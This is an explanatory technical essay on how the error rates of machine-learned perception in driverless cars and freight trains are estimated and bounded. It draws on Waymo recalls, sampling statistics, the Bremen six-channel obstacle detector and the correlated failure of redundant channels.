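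Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. The update may not have solved the problem. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the supposed fix. NHTSA later opened a review of the remedy, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. There may have been more than one cause, since the incident that led NHTSA to open its original investigation involved a car that approached the bus from a side street and passed in front of it.

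### Average scores that hide a weak subgroup

Training minimises an average loss, so a group of people influences the result only in proportion to its share of the data. If group g makes up a share w_g of all pedestrians and the detector misses a fraction e_g of them, the overall miss rate is

E = Σ w_g · e_g.

In an invented example, wheelchair users are 0.2% of the pedestrians in the data. The detector misses 40% of them and 0.5% of everyone else, an overall miss rate of 0.58%. After retraining, it misses 60% of wheelchair users and 0.4% of everyone else, and the overall miss rate falls to 0.52%. The developers would see an improvement, although the detector has become much more dangerous for wheelchair users. Because the group is so small, a gain of 0.1 percentage points for everyone else can offset a loss of up to 50 points for wheelchair users in the overall rate.

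A weakness this large is easy to detect statistically if wheelchair users are evaluated separately. A test set of 10,000 pedestrians would contain about 20 wheelchair users, and the original detector would miss eight of them. But if they are labelled only as "pedestrians", those eight misses are mixed in with 50 others, and developers have no obvious reason to group them together.

Weak subgroups can also be situations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns construction zones on freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the Bay Area cars may have failed to recognise the construction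 zone or may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week at about that time, so these 13 events were roughly one in 200,000 trips over the period. They would barely change an average over all trips. The rate per closed freeway section must have been far higher, since five events happened on one day and seven on another. To see this weakness, a developer has to count closed sections, including those where the cars behaved correctly.

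Flooded roads are similarly rare, but in one case the detection worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down and driving on is suitable in shallow water, but not in water where a car can lose control.

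| Case | What the system treated as alike | Safety goal | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | A person crossing, and a stationary object or traffic in the next lane | Do not hit pedestrians | Classification and path prediction |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | A pickup towed at an angle, and a vehicle that moves normally | Do not hit vehicles ahead | Path prediction |
| Utility pole, 2024 | A pole, and objects that do little damage | Do not hit fixed objects | Perception and the map |
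| Gates and chains, recalled 2025 | Not disclosed | Do not hit barriers | Detection or response |
| School buses, 2025 | A bus waiting for children, and a bus waiting for the car | Stay stopped while the lights flash | Prediction and planning |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Impassable water, and water that a slow car can cross | Do not enter impassable water | Response |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Closed lanes, and open ones | Do not enter closed lanes | Recognition, priorities or both |

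The third column simplifies the goals, and the second is partly an interpretation, because Waymo's filings describe behaviour but little of the software behind it. Even so, a detector with a lower miss rate would probably not have helped with the school buses, the towed pickup or the flooded road, because the cars had detected all of them.

### Why overfitting is a different problem

A model overfits when it learns details of its training images that do not recur elsewhere. It then does much better on those images than on new ones, and developers can detect the gap by testing it on images they held back. An oversimplified model may show no such gap. The toy model that relied on crossing stripes would score perfectly on new images from the same streets, because pedestrians there also keep to the crossings. The following figures are invented but typical of this pattern.

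| Model | Errors on training images | Errors on new images from the same streets | Errors on people away from crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.1% | 6% | 6% |
| Oversimplified | 0.5% | 0.6% | 60% |

A model can be oversimplified even when it is large enough for its task. An underfitted model, one that is too simple for its task overall, does badly even on the training images. The toy model did well on those images, and its two weights were enough to express the correct rule, but nothing in training favored that rule over the one it learned.

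More data usually reduces overfitting, but only if the new images differ substantially from the existing ones. A hundred thousand extra frames from the same few streets mostly repeat the same buildings, the same light and often the same people, so the network can keep relying on those details. For an oversimplified model, more data of the same kind may even be misleading, because it narrows the statistical uncertainty around a good average score while the dangerous cases remain absent or unlabelled. More street images also cannot teach the network to report dogs if its class list has no entry for them.

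### What larger models and wider data can change

Larger models can represent finer distinctions, and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, are not tied to a short class list. Their training data probably includes many dogs, overturned trucks and people in carnival costumes, so they should help most with missing classes. It is less clear that size helps with shortcuts, because a larger network trained on the same images can rely on the same easy cue. Even a correct description of a stopped school bus does not determine whether the car should wait behind it.

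The National Academies think large generative models, including vision-language models, could be useful for producing additional training data, including rare combinations such as a pedestrian at night with a bicycle and no crossing nearby. Someone still has to know which combinations to ask for. Methods that mathematically verify a network's behaviour work on small image collections, but they are orders of magnitude short of the scale of current perception models. The Academies consider it infeasible to scale these methods up enough to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the very large general-purpose models that include vision-language models. Switching to a larger model may therefore reduce blind spots but make it harder for a developer to show where the remaining ones are.

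Waymo's recall reports offer only indirect evidence, because they do not describe the size or training of its networks. They do show that blind spots continued to turn up in 2026, after Waymo had driven far more than most developers ever will. Waymo's immediate remedy for flooding was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a raised risk of flooded fast roads, rather than to improve the model, while it developed a permanent fix. It did improve recognition of construction zones, and it resumed freeway driving in late June. The Straits Times reported that later in 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and that the company stopped freeway operations throughout the United States and issued another recall over closed lanes.

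Recalls are a biased sample because they record failures and leave out the unusual situations that better models have learned to handle. Waymo's low crash rates suggest that there are many such situations. But a fleet can reduce its total crashes while its model still lacks a distinction that a safety goal requires.

### Finding the missing distinctions before release

A hazard analysis can start from the actions the car must take. Engineers list situations that require different actions and check whether the system distinguishes them. In hindsight, this could have exposed the weakness in Uber's design on paper. An engineer could have drawn up a table with object classes as rows, possible movements as columns, and the software's predicted path in each cell. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. The row for unknown objects would have contained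 only "stationary", so the table would have shown no path across the road for an unknown object.

Turning a safety goal into something a computer can check is often the hard part. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can translate this goal into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and its distance from the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. With a camera, the translation depends on the learned model and the classes it can recognize.

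A review of that list should cover how the system uses the classes as well as their names. Reviewers can ask how the car responds to an object that fits no class, and whether every member of a class calls for the same response. They can also ask which temporary states matter, since a system that recognises a school bus must also report its flashing lights and give them priority. Finally, they can ask what information the software discards. In Tempe, it discarded the woman's path when her classification changed. The Straits Times reports a more recent collision in which a Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily hid the officer from view. A system that discards a person's instructions when it loses sight of them can fail in this way even if it recognises officers perfectly.

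For subgroups, developers need test labels that record features such as clothing, mobility aids, posture, lighting and distance from a crossing. They can then report the worst group's miss rate next to the average. Burton recommends choosing test inputs so that they cover different classes of input and include difficult edge cases, because errors are not spread evenly over all inputs. The National Academies propose public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be. Developers would have to keep risk below a limit for a whole range of scenario frequencies instead of one assumed mix. If p_s is the frequency of scenario s, e_s the model's error rate in it and c_s the harm per error, the requirement is

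Σ p_s · e_s · c_s ≤ B for every mix of frequencies in the range.

If the range includes every possible mix of scenarios, it includes one made up entirely of the worst scenario, so the model must satisfy e_s · c_s ≤ B in each scenario separately, and a good average can't compensate for a weak one. However, rare scenarios then count as much as common ones, and the Academies warn that a model trained to be robust in this way may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. A possible compromise is a narrower range, such as one that allows up to ten times the expected share of construction zones.

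Testers can look for shortcuts by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same. If painting out the stripes of a crossing makes the detector miss the person on it, the detector was relying on the stripes. Other tools highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model's output. The National Academies compare these tools to debuggers for data, which help people find false correlations but take a lot of labour.

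Failures that depend on a combination of conditions remain the hardest to find. Burton describes analyses that work forwards from a model's possible weaknesses to their consequences, and others that work backwards from a failure to its causes. Waymo could name the four conditions behind the utility pole recall by working backwards from one collision. To find them by working forwards, testers would have had to combine manoeuvres, objects, map errors and surroundings. Ten options for each would give 10,000 combinations. A few hundred simulations are enough to cover every pair of options, but the pole was dangerous only when all four conditions occurred together.

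## Showing by test that the error rate is met

A search for missing distinctions can reveal that a detector fails in certain situations, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in use. Developers estimate that by running the finished system on a sample of encounters and counting the failures. But a low count can be luck. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 without a failure.

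### The rule of three

Suppose that the encounters are independent trials and that the system fails in each with the same probability p. The probability of no failures in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p for which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

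p ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The system that warns pilots of No Entry signs may miss at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them. To show this, its developers need 3/(2 × 10⁻⁴) = 15,000 encounters in which the system confirms every sign, or 7,500 flights at the assumed two signs per flight.

If a system's error rate exceeds the limit, a test at 95% confidence will pass it at most one time in twenty. The probability that a particular system meets the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how good the system was expected to be before the test.

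A test that allows no failures also rejects many adequate systems. A system with half the permitted failure rate averages 1.5 failures in 15,000 encounters, so it has only a 22% chance of passing. Developers can allow a few failures if they lengthen the test and decide in advance how many to allow.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
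|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

### Rates too low to measure

Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand vehicles driving around the clock would need almost three and a half years to do this. For the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour used in aviation for catastrophic failures, the same fleet would need about 340 years.

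*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing of conventional software could not establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Running several versions of the software side by side did not solve the problem, because testing could not establish that the versions fail independently.

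Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached it through prediction. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s).

When s = t, this is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures, unless the observer has other reasons for confidence.

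Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Waymo's crash statistics cover 170 million driverless miles, which would be too few even without a death, and Waymo changed its software several times over that distance.

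Dividing the risk limit reduces the amount of testing needed. In the shuttle example, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour became a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ missed people per encounter, which 60,000 encounters without a miss would support. But a person steps into the shuttle's path only once in 100 hours, so 60,000 natural encounters would take six million hours of driving. The developers would have to stage or simulate most of them, and then argue that these encounters resemble real ones. The camera alone is allowed to miss 0.5% of people, and 600 encounters without a miss are enough to support that. This smaller test is useful only if the laser scanner fails independently of the camera, which the test doesn't check.

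### How many images, and how many encounters

For the sign detector, Pai calculates a sample size per image. The measured miss rate must be at most 10% and the true rate at most 12.4%, so the test has to be large enough to keep the two close together. Hoeffding's inequality supplies a guarantee. For η independent samples of any quantity between 0 and 1,

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²),

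where ε is the tolerance. Setting the right-hand side to a chosen probability δ and solving for η gives

η ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

Pai sets ε to half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, or 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The test then needs 7.601/0.000288 images, which rounds up to 26,393. If the measured rate were 10%, the true rate would be at most 11.2%, with at most one chance in 1,000 that the sample was misleading.

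The inequality holds for any distribution, so its sample size is pessimistic. Pai points out that a normal approximation could give a smaller sample. For a miss rate near 10%, that would be only about 6,000 images. Either way, the sample grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so narrowing the tolerance tenfold would raise Pai's figure to 2.6 million.

The formula requires independent images, whereas a camera delivers twelve similar ones per encounter, so 26,393 images come from only about 2,200 encounters. Statisticians correct for this by working out how much the similarity inflates the variance of the average. The sum of m results contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. If any two results from the same encounter have a correlation of ρ, each covariance is ρ times a variance, and the total is larger than for independent results by the factor

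1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With twelve images per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 6.5, so the 26,393 images are equivalent to about 4,060 independent ones. Using 4,060 in the formula raises the tolerance from 0.012 to 0.031. With a measured miss rate of 10%, the true rate could therefore be 13.1%, which is above the limit. To restore the original tolerance, developers would need about 171,600 images from 14,300 encounters.

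This is only a rule of thumb, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance. A stricter method treats the share of misses in each encounter as one sample, which leaves 2,199 samples and a tolerance of 0.042.

A good result per image would also not show that the system meets the limit per sign. If the system confirmed the sign in all 2,199 encounters, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of missed signs at 1.4 × 10⁻³, about seven times the limit. The 15,000 encounters are the more relevant target, and they need to be independent too. Suppose developers record 100 approaches to each of 150 signs. If the outcome depends entirely on the sign's design and position, they have only 150 independent samples, and a test with no misses shows only that the system misses fewer than 2% of signs.

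### The Bremen method

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen proposed using the network's own structure to define which images count as different. Their paper, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), studied obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. The detection system has redundant channels, so each network can miss 4% of obstacles.

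They first calculated that plain random sampling would require 367,702 independent images of obstacles to show with 99.9% confidence that a network with a measured miss rate of 4% has a true miss rate of at most 4.1%. Their main objection to this method is that nobody can show that the images are independent. A tester may consider a cow and a parked car quite different obstacles, but the network may process both through the same internal features, leaving other parts of it untested.

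The alternative has four steps:

1. An analysis of the trained network divides the space of possible images into classes. Two images belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines through that space connects them and the network's classification stays the same along the whole chain. Comparing the classification with the label shows whether the class contains correct answers, misses, false positives or obstacles of the wrong type.
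2. The testers draw random images in batches, each large enough to include at least one image from every known class. If a batch fails to cover them all, the testers enlarge the batches and regroup the images they already have.
3. They count the misses in each batch. The average over the batches estimates the residual error rate, and the spread between batches determines an upper confidence limit.
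4. They add the probability that an image belongs to a class that nobody has found, and assume that the network misses the obstacle in every such image.

In symbols, the estimate is

p ≈ Σ p_c + p*,

where the sum runs over all known classes c of missed obstacles, p_c is the probability that an image falls into class c, and p* is the probability that it falls into an undiscovered class.

The batch size comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many packets a collector must buy on average to own every coupon. Peleska and colleagues assumed ten types of obstacle with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. They assumed three classes of misses and three of false positives for each combination, or 330 classes in all. If misses make up 2% of all images and false positives another 2%, each class has a probability of about 0.00012. A random sample then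 needs 52,617 images on average to cover every class, and 90,000 were always enough in their simulations.

With five batches of 90,000 images, an average miss rate of 2.0% and a standard deviation between batches of 0.025 percentage points, the upper limit is

0.020 + 7.173 × 0.00025/√5 ≈ 0.021.

The factor 7.173 is large because five batches say little about the true spread.

This limit is a share of all images, whereas the 4% in the calculation for plain sampling is a share of images with obstacles. Half of the images in the example contain an obstacle, so the estimated miss rate per obstacle image is 4%, with an upper limit of about 4.2%. A developer would have to express the result with the same denominator as the requirement before comparing the two.

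Plain sampling with the same 450,000 images would give almost the same upper limit, so the classes don't make the estimate more precise. They can still provide evidence that the test has exercised every known way the network arrives at an answer, including rare ones.

The fourth step addresses images that show an obstacle but belong to none of the known classes, and that the network classifies as clear track. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) already considered such images. If none of the 450,000 test images falls into a new class, the rule of three bounds the combined probability of all undiscovered classes at about 7 × 10⁻⁶. That is negligible next to 2%, but the bound holds only for images from the same source as the test images. If the test contains no snow, for example, the bound doesn't cover classes that appear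 only in snow.

The worked example demonstrates the sampling arithmetic, but its classes and probabilities are fictitious because no public data set of real railway obstacles existed. It therefore doesn't show that engineers can find the classes of a full-sized detector, or that the classes would be few enough to cover. The method also assumes that all images in a class have the same correct answer. The network's classification can't ensure this by itself, since the network answers "no obstacle" both for a clear track and for a track with a person it overlooked. If one class contained both, labelling the class from one representative image would hide the misses.

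Peleska and colleagues discuss subset sampling, a method by Shi and colleagues for estimating far lower error rates. Measuring an error rate of 10⁻¹² directly would take about 10¹³ images. Subset sampling instead starts with a weaker definition of failure that many images meet, and tightens it in steps. If one image in ten meets the first definition, one in ten of those meets the next, and so on, twelve steps lead to 10⁻¹², and each step needs only a moderate sample. Peleska and colleagues object that the method ignores the network's internal structure, and that nobody needs such a low rate from a single network if redundant channels can tolerate 4%. They also doubt that current training methods can guarantee an error rate below 1%.

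### Tests designed to make the detector fail

Random sampling mostly tests situations that the detector handles well. Software testers sometimes instead list the types of defect that tend to recur and design tests to expose them. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts this approach to learned models. Testers choose a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of conditions the test set contains, and add images until the measure reaches its target value. If the model's performance then falls, the new images have exposed a weakness, and the testers move on to another type of defect.

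The researchers tried this on a network that recognises stop signs, using a collection of German traffic signs. The network missed 3.33% of stop signs on the original test images. When they added artificial snow, which the collection lacked, the miss rate rose to 32.6%. It reached 98.33% on synthetic images designed to activate combinations of neurons that the original images did not activate.

A second network marked the railway track and other objects in pictures taken from trains and trams. A standard score for how well the marked areas overlap the labelled ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9% in artificial fog. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of conditions on the researchers' list, but the weather conditions on that list included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. A coverage figure measures only the conditions someone thought to list. It also doesn't show how many images there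 are of each combination, because a single image is enough to count a combination as covered.

None of these results measures the error rate in use. Artificial snow may be easier or harder for a model than real snow, and images built to activate unusual neurons may never occur on a road. Sahu and Carlan used altered images because they lacked the resources to collect real ones, and they leave open whether synthetic data can replace real data in such tests.

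### Weighting results by expected use

The failure probability weights each input by how often it occurs, and testers can combine results for separate conditions in the same way. With the stop-sign network's two miss rates, and taking the artificial snow at face value, 2% snow in operation gives

0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6% = 3.9%.

Testers can include a far higher share of snow in the test than occurs in driving, measure the error rate in snow precisely, and then correct for the imbalance.

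*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses this principle. An earlier version of the model, by Zhao and colleagues and summarised by Sahu and Carlan, divides the input space into small cells and estimates how likely an input in operation is to fall in each cell and how reliably the network behaves there. Combining the two estimates over all cells gives the expected failure rate. The method can use information about the neighbourhood of each test image as well as the image itself. A grid over pixel values would have far too many cells to assess, so testers must describe images by far fewer features, and the result then depends on whether those features capture what makes the network fail.

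Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, set out the form that a use-weighted result should take:

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The guarantee is that the error probability in operation is at most ε, with confidence greater than 1 − δ. A test of 15,000 encounters with no errors supports this for ε = 2 × 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, if the encounters are independent and representative of operation. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing verification and testing methods can't provide such a guarantee for a large network alone. They sketch a way to obtain one by adding a monitor, but leave the last step of the derivation to future work.

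Both ε and δ describe chance in drawing the sample. Neither covers doubt about whether the sample was fair. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) address this second kind of doubt in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, using subjective logic. This is a calculus that splits a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. In its standard form, r successes and s failures give

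belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

Nine successes in ten trials give a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 trials, belief rises to 0.90 and uncertainty falls almost to zero. If an assessor then gives the test data a trust of only 0.8, one common rule multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.8 and assigns the rest to uncertainty, which rises to about 0.2. Another million images from the same source would not reduce it further. This matches common sense better than a confidence interval that shrinks indefinitely, but someone has to choose the trust value. Pai adds that the 2024 paper does not explain how to derive target values for the metrics from the safety goals.

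### Wrong labels

A test compares the detector's answers with labels, and some labels are wrong. For a yes/no question, let e be the detector's true error rate and ℓ the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured error rate is

e + ℓ − 2eℓ,

because the test records an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong. With 1% wrong labels, a perfect detector appears to err in 1% of images, and a detector with a true error rate of 0.1% appears to err in 1.1%. A test with such labels can't show that a rate is far below 1%.

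Some disagreement between labellers is unavoidable, since two people may label the same blurred image differently. Bensalem and colleagues divide a model's error into a part due to imperfect training, a part due to the limits of the network's design, and a part that would remain even for the best possible classifier. The last part arises when the right label is uncertain. Further training can't reduce it, although better data collection can.

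Developers can have people review every apparent failure and discard those where the detector was right and the label wrong. This review does not find cases where both are wrong in the same way. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly people in dark clothes at night, and the detector overlooks the same people, the test records no failures. The true miss rate would be 10⁻³, five times the limit for the No Entry signs. A larger test with the same labellers would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. A laser scan of the same scene, or labels made from later images in which the person is closer, could expose some of these cases.

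### Changed conditions and retrained models

Even a correct estimate applies only to the conditions in which the developers collected the test data, and when the error rate is low, small changes in those conditions matter. If airports introduce a new sign design that the system always misses, and that design accounts for one encounter in 1,000, the rate of missed signs rises by 10⁻³. This increase cannot be detected from the 15,000 encounters without a miss that were recorded before the change.

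Retraining changes the detector, so a clean test of the old network doesn't bound the failure rate of the new one. A team that retrains every month needs either 15,000 new encounters each time or a way to reuse its recordings. Reuse is technically easy for the sign detector, because its output doesn't affect what the camera has already filmed. But recordings that the team has used to correct failures no longer count as fresh test data, because the new network will do well on those cases.

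Choosing among several candidates is less harmful if the team fixes them all before it looks at any results. To make the guarantee hold for k candidates at once, it divides δ by k in the Hoeffding formula. For 100 candidates, Pai's sample grows only from about 26,400 to 42,400 images. Repeated attempts are worse. If a team submits 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and each tested on fresh data, the probability that at least one passes is

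1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

An assessor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one that passed.

Some of the old evidence can carry over. Whenever the new system misses a sign, either the old system missed it too or the two gave different answers. The new failure rate is therefore at most the old rate plus the rate at which the systems disagree. A team can find disagreements in unlabelled recordings. If the two systems gave the same confirmed answer in a million independent encounters, the rule of three would add only 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the old bound. After a real retraining, they'll almost certainly disagree in some encounters, and people then have to check which system was right, but that is much less work than labelling a million encounters. The saving shrinks as the new network's answers differ more from the old one's, and a team that has retrained to remove a serious weakness will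 usually want them to differ.

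## Lowering the error rate with redundant channels and monitors

No current detector comes close to a miss rate as low as one in a million obstacles. A vehicle can still meet that limit if a single detector's miss is not enough to endanger anyone. Engineers can install several detectors, or channels, so that the vehicle overlooks an obstacle only if all of them miss it. They can also add a monitor, which checks the detector during operation and triggers a safe reaction, such as braking, when something looks wrong. An error then does harm only if the monitor also misses it.

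Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, conclude that a single learned component cannot reach the integrity that most safety-critical railway uses require. Their remedies include pairing it with conventional software, combining the outputs of dissimilar networks by vote, monitoring it in operation, and checking its output against maps and satellite positions.

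The miss rates of independent channels multiply, as with the shuttle's camera and laser scanner, so two channels that each miss 4% of obstacles both miss the same one in 0.16% of cases. But if either channel can stop the vehicle, the system has more false positives, because a false positive from either one causes a stop.

### Six channels on a driverless freight train

The Bremen researchers designed their obstacle detector for driverless freight trains on ordinary European lines, where people, animals, fallen trees and cars on level crossings can block the track. Its basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel classifies images with a neural network, the other with conventional image-processing software. A component called a voter combines the two results, reporting an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels disagree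 for long, it also reports a fault.

The full system has three such modules, with differently trained networks and different conventional software. Another voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it or a voter fails.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* sets the limit for freight trains at 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, on the grounds that their collisions endanger fewer people than those of passenger trains. Peleska and colleagues would keep a driver on board trains carrying dangerous goods. The claim covers speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection on faster trains.

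The calculation assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, which developers would have to confirm by testing, and that a train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice in 24 hours. If all six channels err independently, the hazard rate is

2/24 × (0.04 × 0.04)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times below the limit. The same formula gives the rates for smaller systems.

| Arrangement | Channels that must all miss | Missed obstacles per hour |
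|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules | 4 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules | 6 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The researchers calculated the figure for one module with a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. In the model, an image passes through the camera, the classifier and the wiring to the voter, and each stage can fail. A program then computed the probability of ending in a state where an obstacle is present but the module raises no alarm. Faults in cameras and voters had little effect, and the result was essentially the product of the two miss rates. The 4% is an assumption, but not an optimistic one, since the researchers cite reports that neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%.

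A fault in a voter can still cause the whole system to fail, and adding modules does not make such a fault less likely. The calculation relies on the voters meeting the strictest railway integrity level.

Requiring unanimity also makes unnecessary stops more frequent. If each channel reported a non-existent obstacle once in 100 hours, the train would stop unnecessarily about once in 17 hours. Peleska and colleagues suggest that better channels would allow a majority vote among the modules, which would prevent many of these stops. With a majority vote, the train overlooks an obstacle if two of the three modules miss it, so the hazard rate is about 2/24 × 3 × 0.0016², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. To meet the limit, each channel's miss rate would have to fall from 4% to about 2.5%.

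Other railway researchers would accept far more misses. Thomas and Conrad report that safe.trAIn, a project on learned perception for trains, considers a failure probability of 1% per demand appropriate. With two demands a day, that is 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than 8,000 times the Bremen limit. A single module would meet the safe.trAIn limit. One argument for a lenient limit is that human drivers often cannot stop in time. In a study that Thomas and Conrad cite, drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

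### What a test on pixels can establish

The Bremen result depends on multiplying six miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Under the European railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts as protection against random hardware faults, but not against errors in software or in a trained network. The researchers therefore also rely on ISO 21448 and on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which both cover errors that remain after training.

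Bad weather is the obvious common cause of failure, since it can degrade every camera at once. The researchers expect the channels to detect this. Dense fog produces identical successive images with no discernible shapes, while snow or a sandstorm looks like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault, which stops the train. This approach handles plainly useless images, but it is less convincing for dusk or light rain, when the images look normal but a dark object is hard to see.

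To rule out other common causes, the researchers propose a statistical test of what each channel relies on. By independence they mean that the channels reach their answers for different reasons. For example, one might recognise a car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. The test has three steps:

1. Both channels classify the same sequence of test images.
2. For each image and channel, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to the answer and marks them in a grid.
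3. A chi-squared test, which compares how often things occur together with how often they would do so by chance, checks whether the two series of grids are independent.

If the test shows dependence, the developers retrain the network or change its layers. If it doesn't, the researchers conclude that misses are independent too and multiply the miss rates. They do not report running the test on a pair of channels.

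The conclusion does not follow, because channels that rely on different pixels can still fail together. At dusk, for example, both the wheels and the grille of a dark car are hard to see. Independent pixels would guarantee independent misses only if the marked pixels alone determined whether a channel misses, and the researchers do not show this. The test could also reject a good pair of channels. When both channels work, their essential pixels should lie on the obstacle, wherever it is in the image, so the two grids will tend to be correlated even if the channels' rare misses are independent.

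A more direct test would count joint misses. Suppose two channels each miss 400 of 10,000 obstacles. Independence predicts 16 joint misses, and a chi-squared test at the 5% level would detect dependence if there were 24 or more. This test is useful for a pair of channels, but it cannot justify multiplying six miss rates together. If one obstacle in 10,000 is of a kind no channel can detect, the expected number of joint misses rises only from 16 to 17, too small a change to notice, but the hazard rate rises to 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 83 times the limit.

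To meet the limit, the whole system may miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Testing that directly would take 2.5 million independent obstacles, with none missed by every channel. Assuming that the channels fail independently avoids this test, but testing cannot establish that assumption either, as Butler and Finelli found for conventional software.

### Why separately built channels fail together

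Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped that several teams writing the same program separately would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why even completely separate development does not produce independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version developed in this way fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

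P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. The first term is what independence predicts. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the two versions fail together more often than independence predicts.

A small share of hard images is enough to make the difference large. In this invented example, misses are independent within each kind of image.

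| Kind of image | Share of images | Misses by each channel | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 10⁻² |
| All | 100% | 0.11% | 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two channels' overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.0011 × 0.0011, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but the true rate is about 80 times higher. Almost all joint misses occur in the hard images, where the second channel catches nine in ten of the first channel's misses. The second channel is still worth having because it makes a miss 11 times less likely overall, but a developer who multiplied the overall rates would claim that it makes a miss 900 times less likely.

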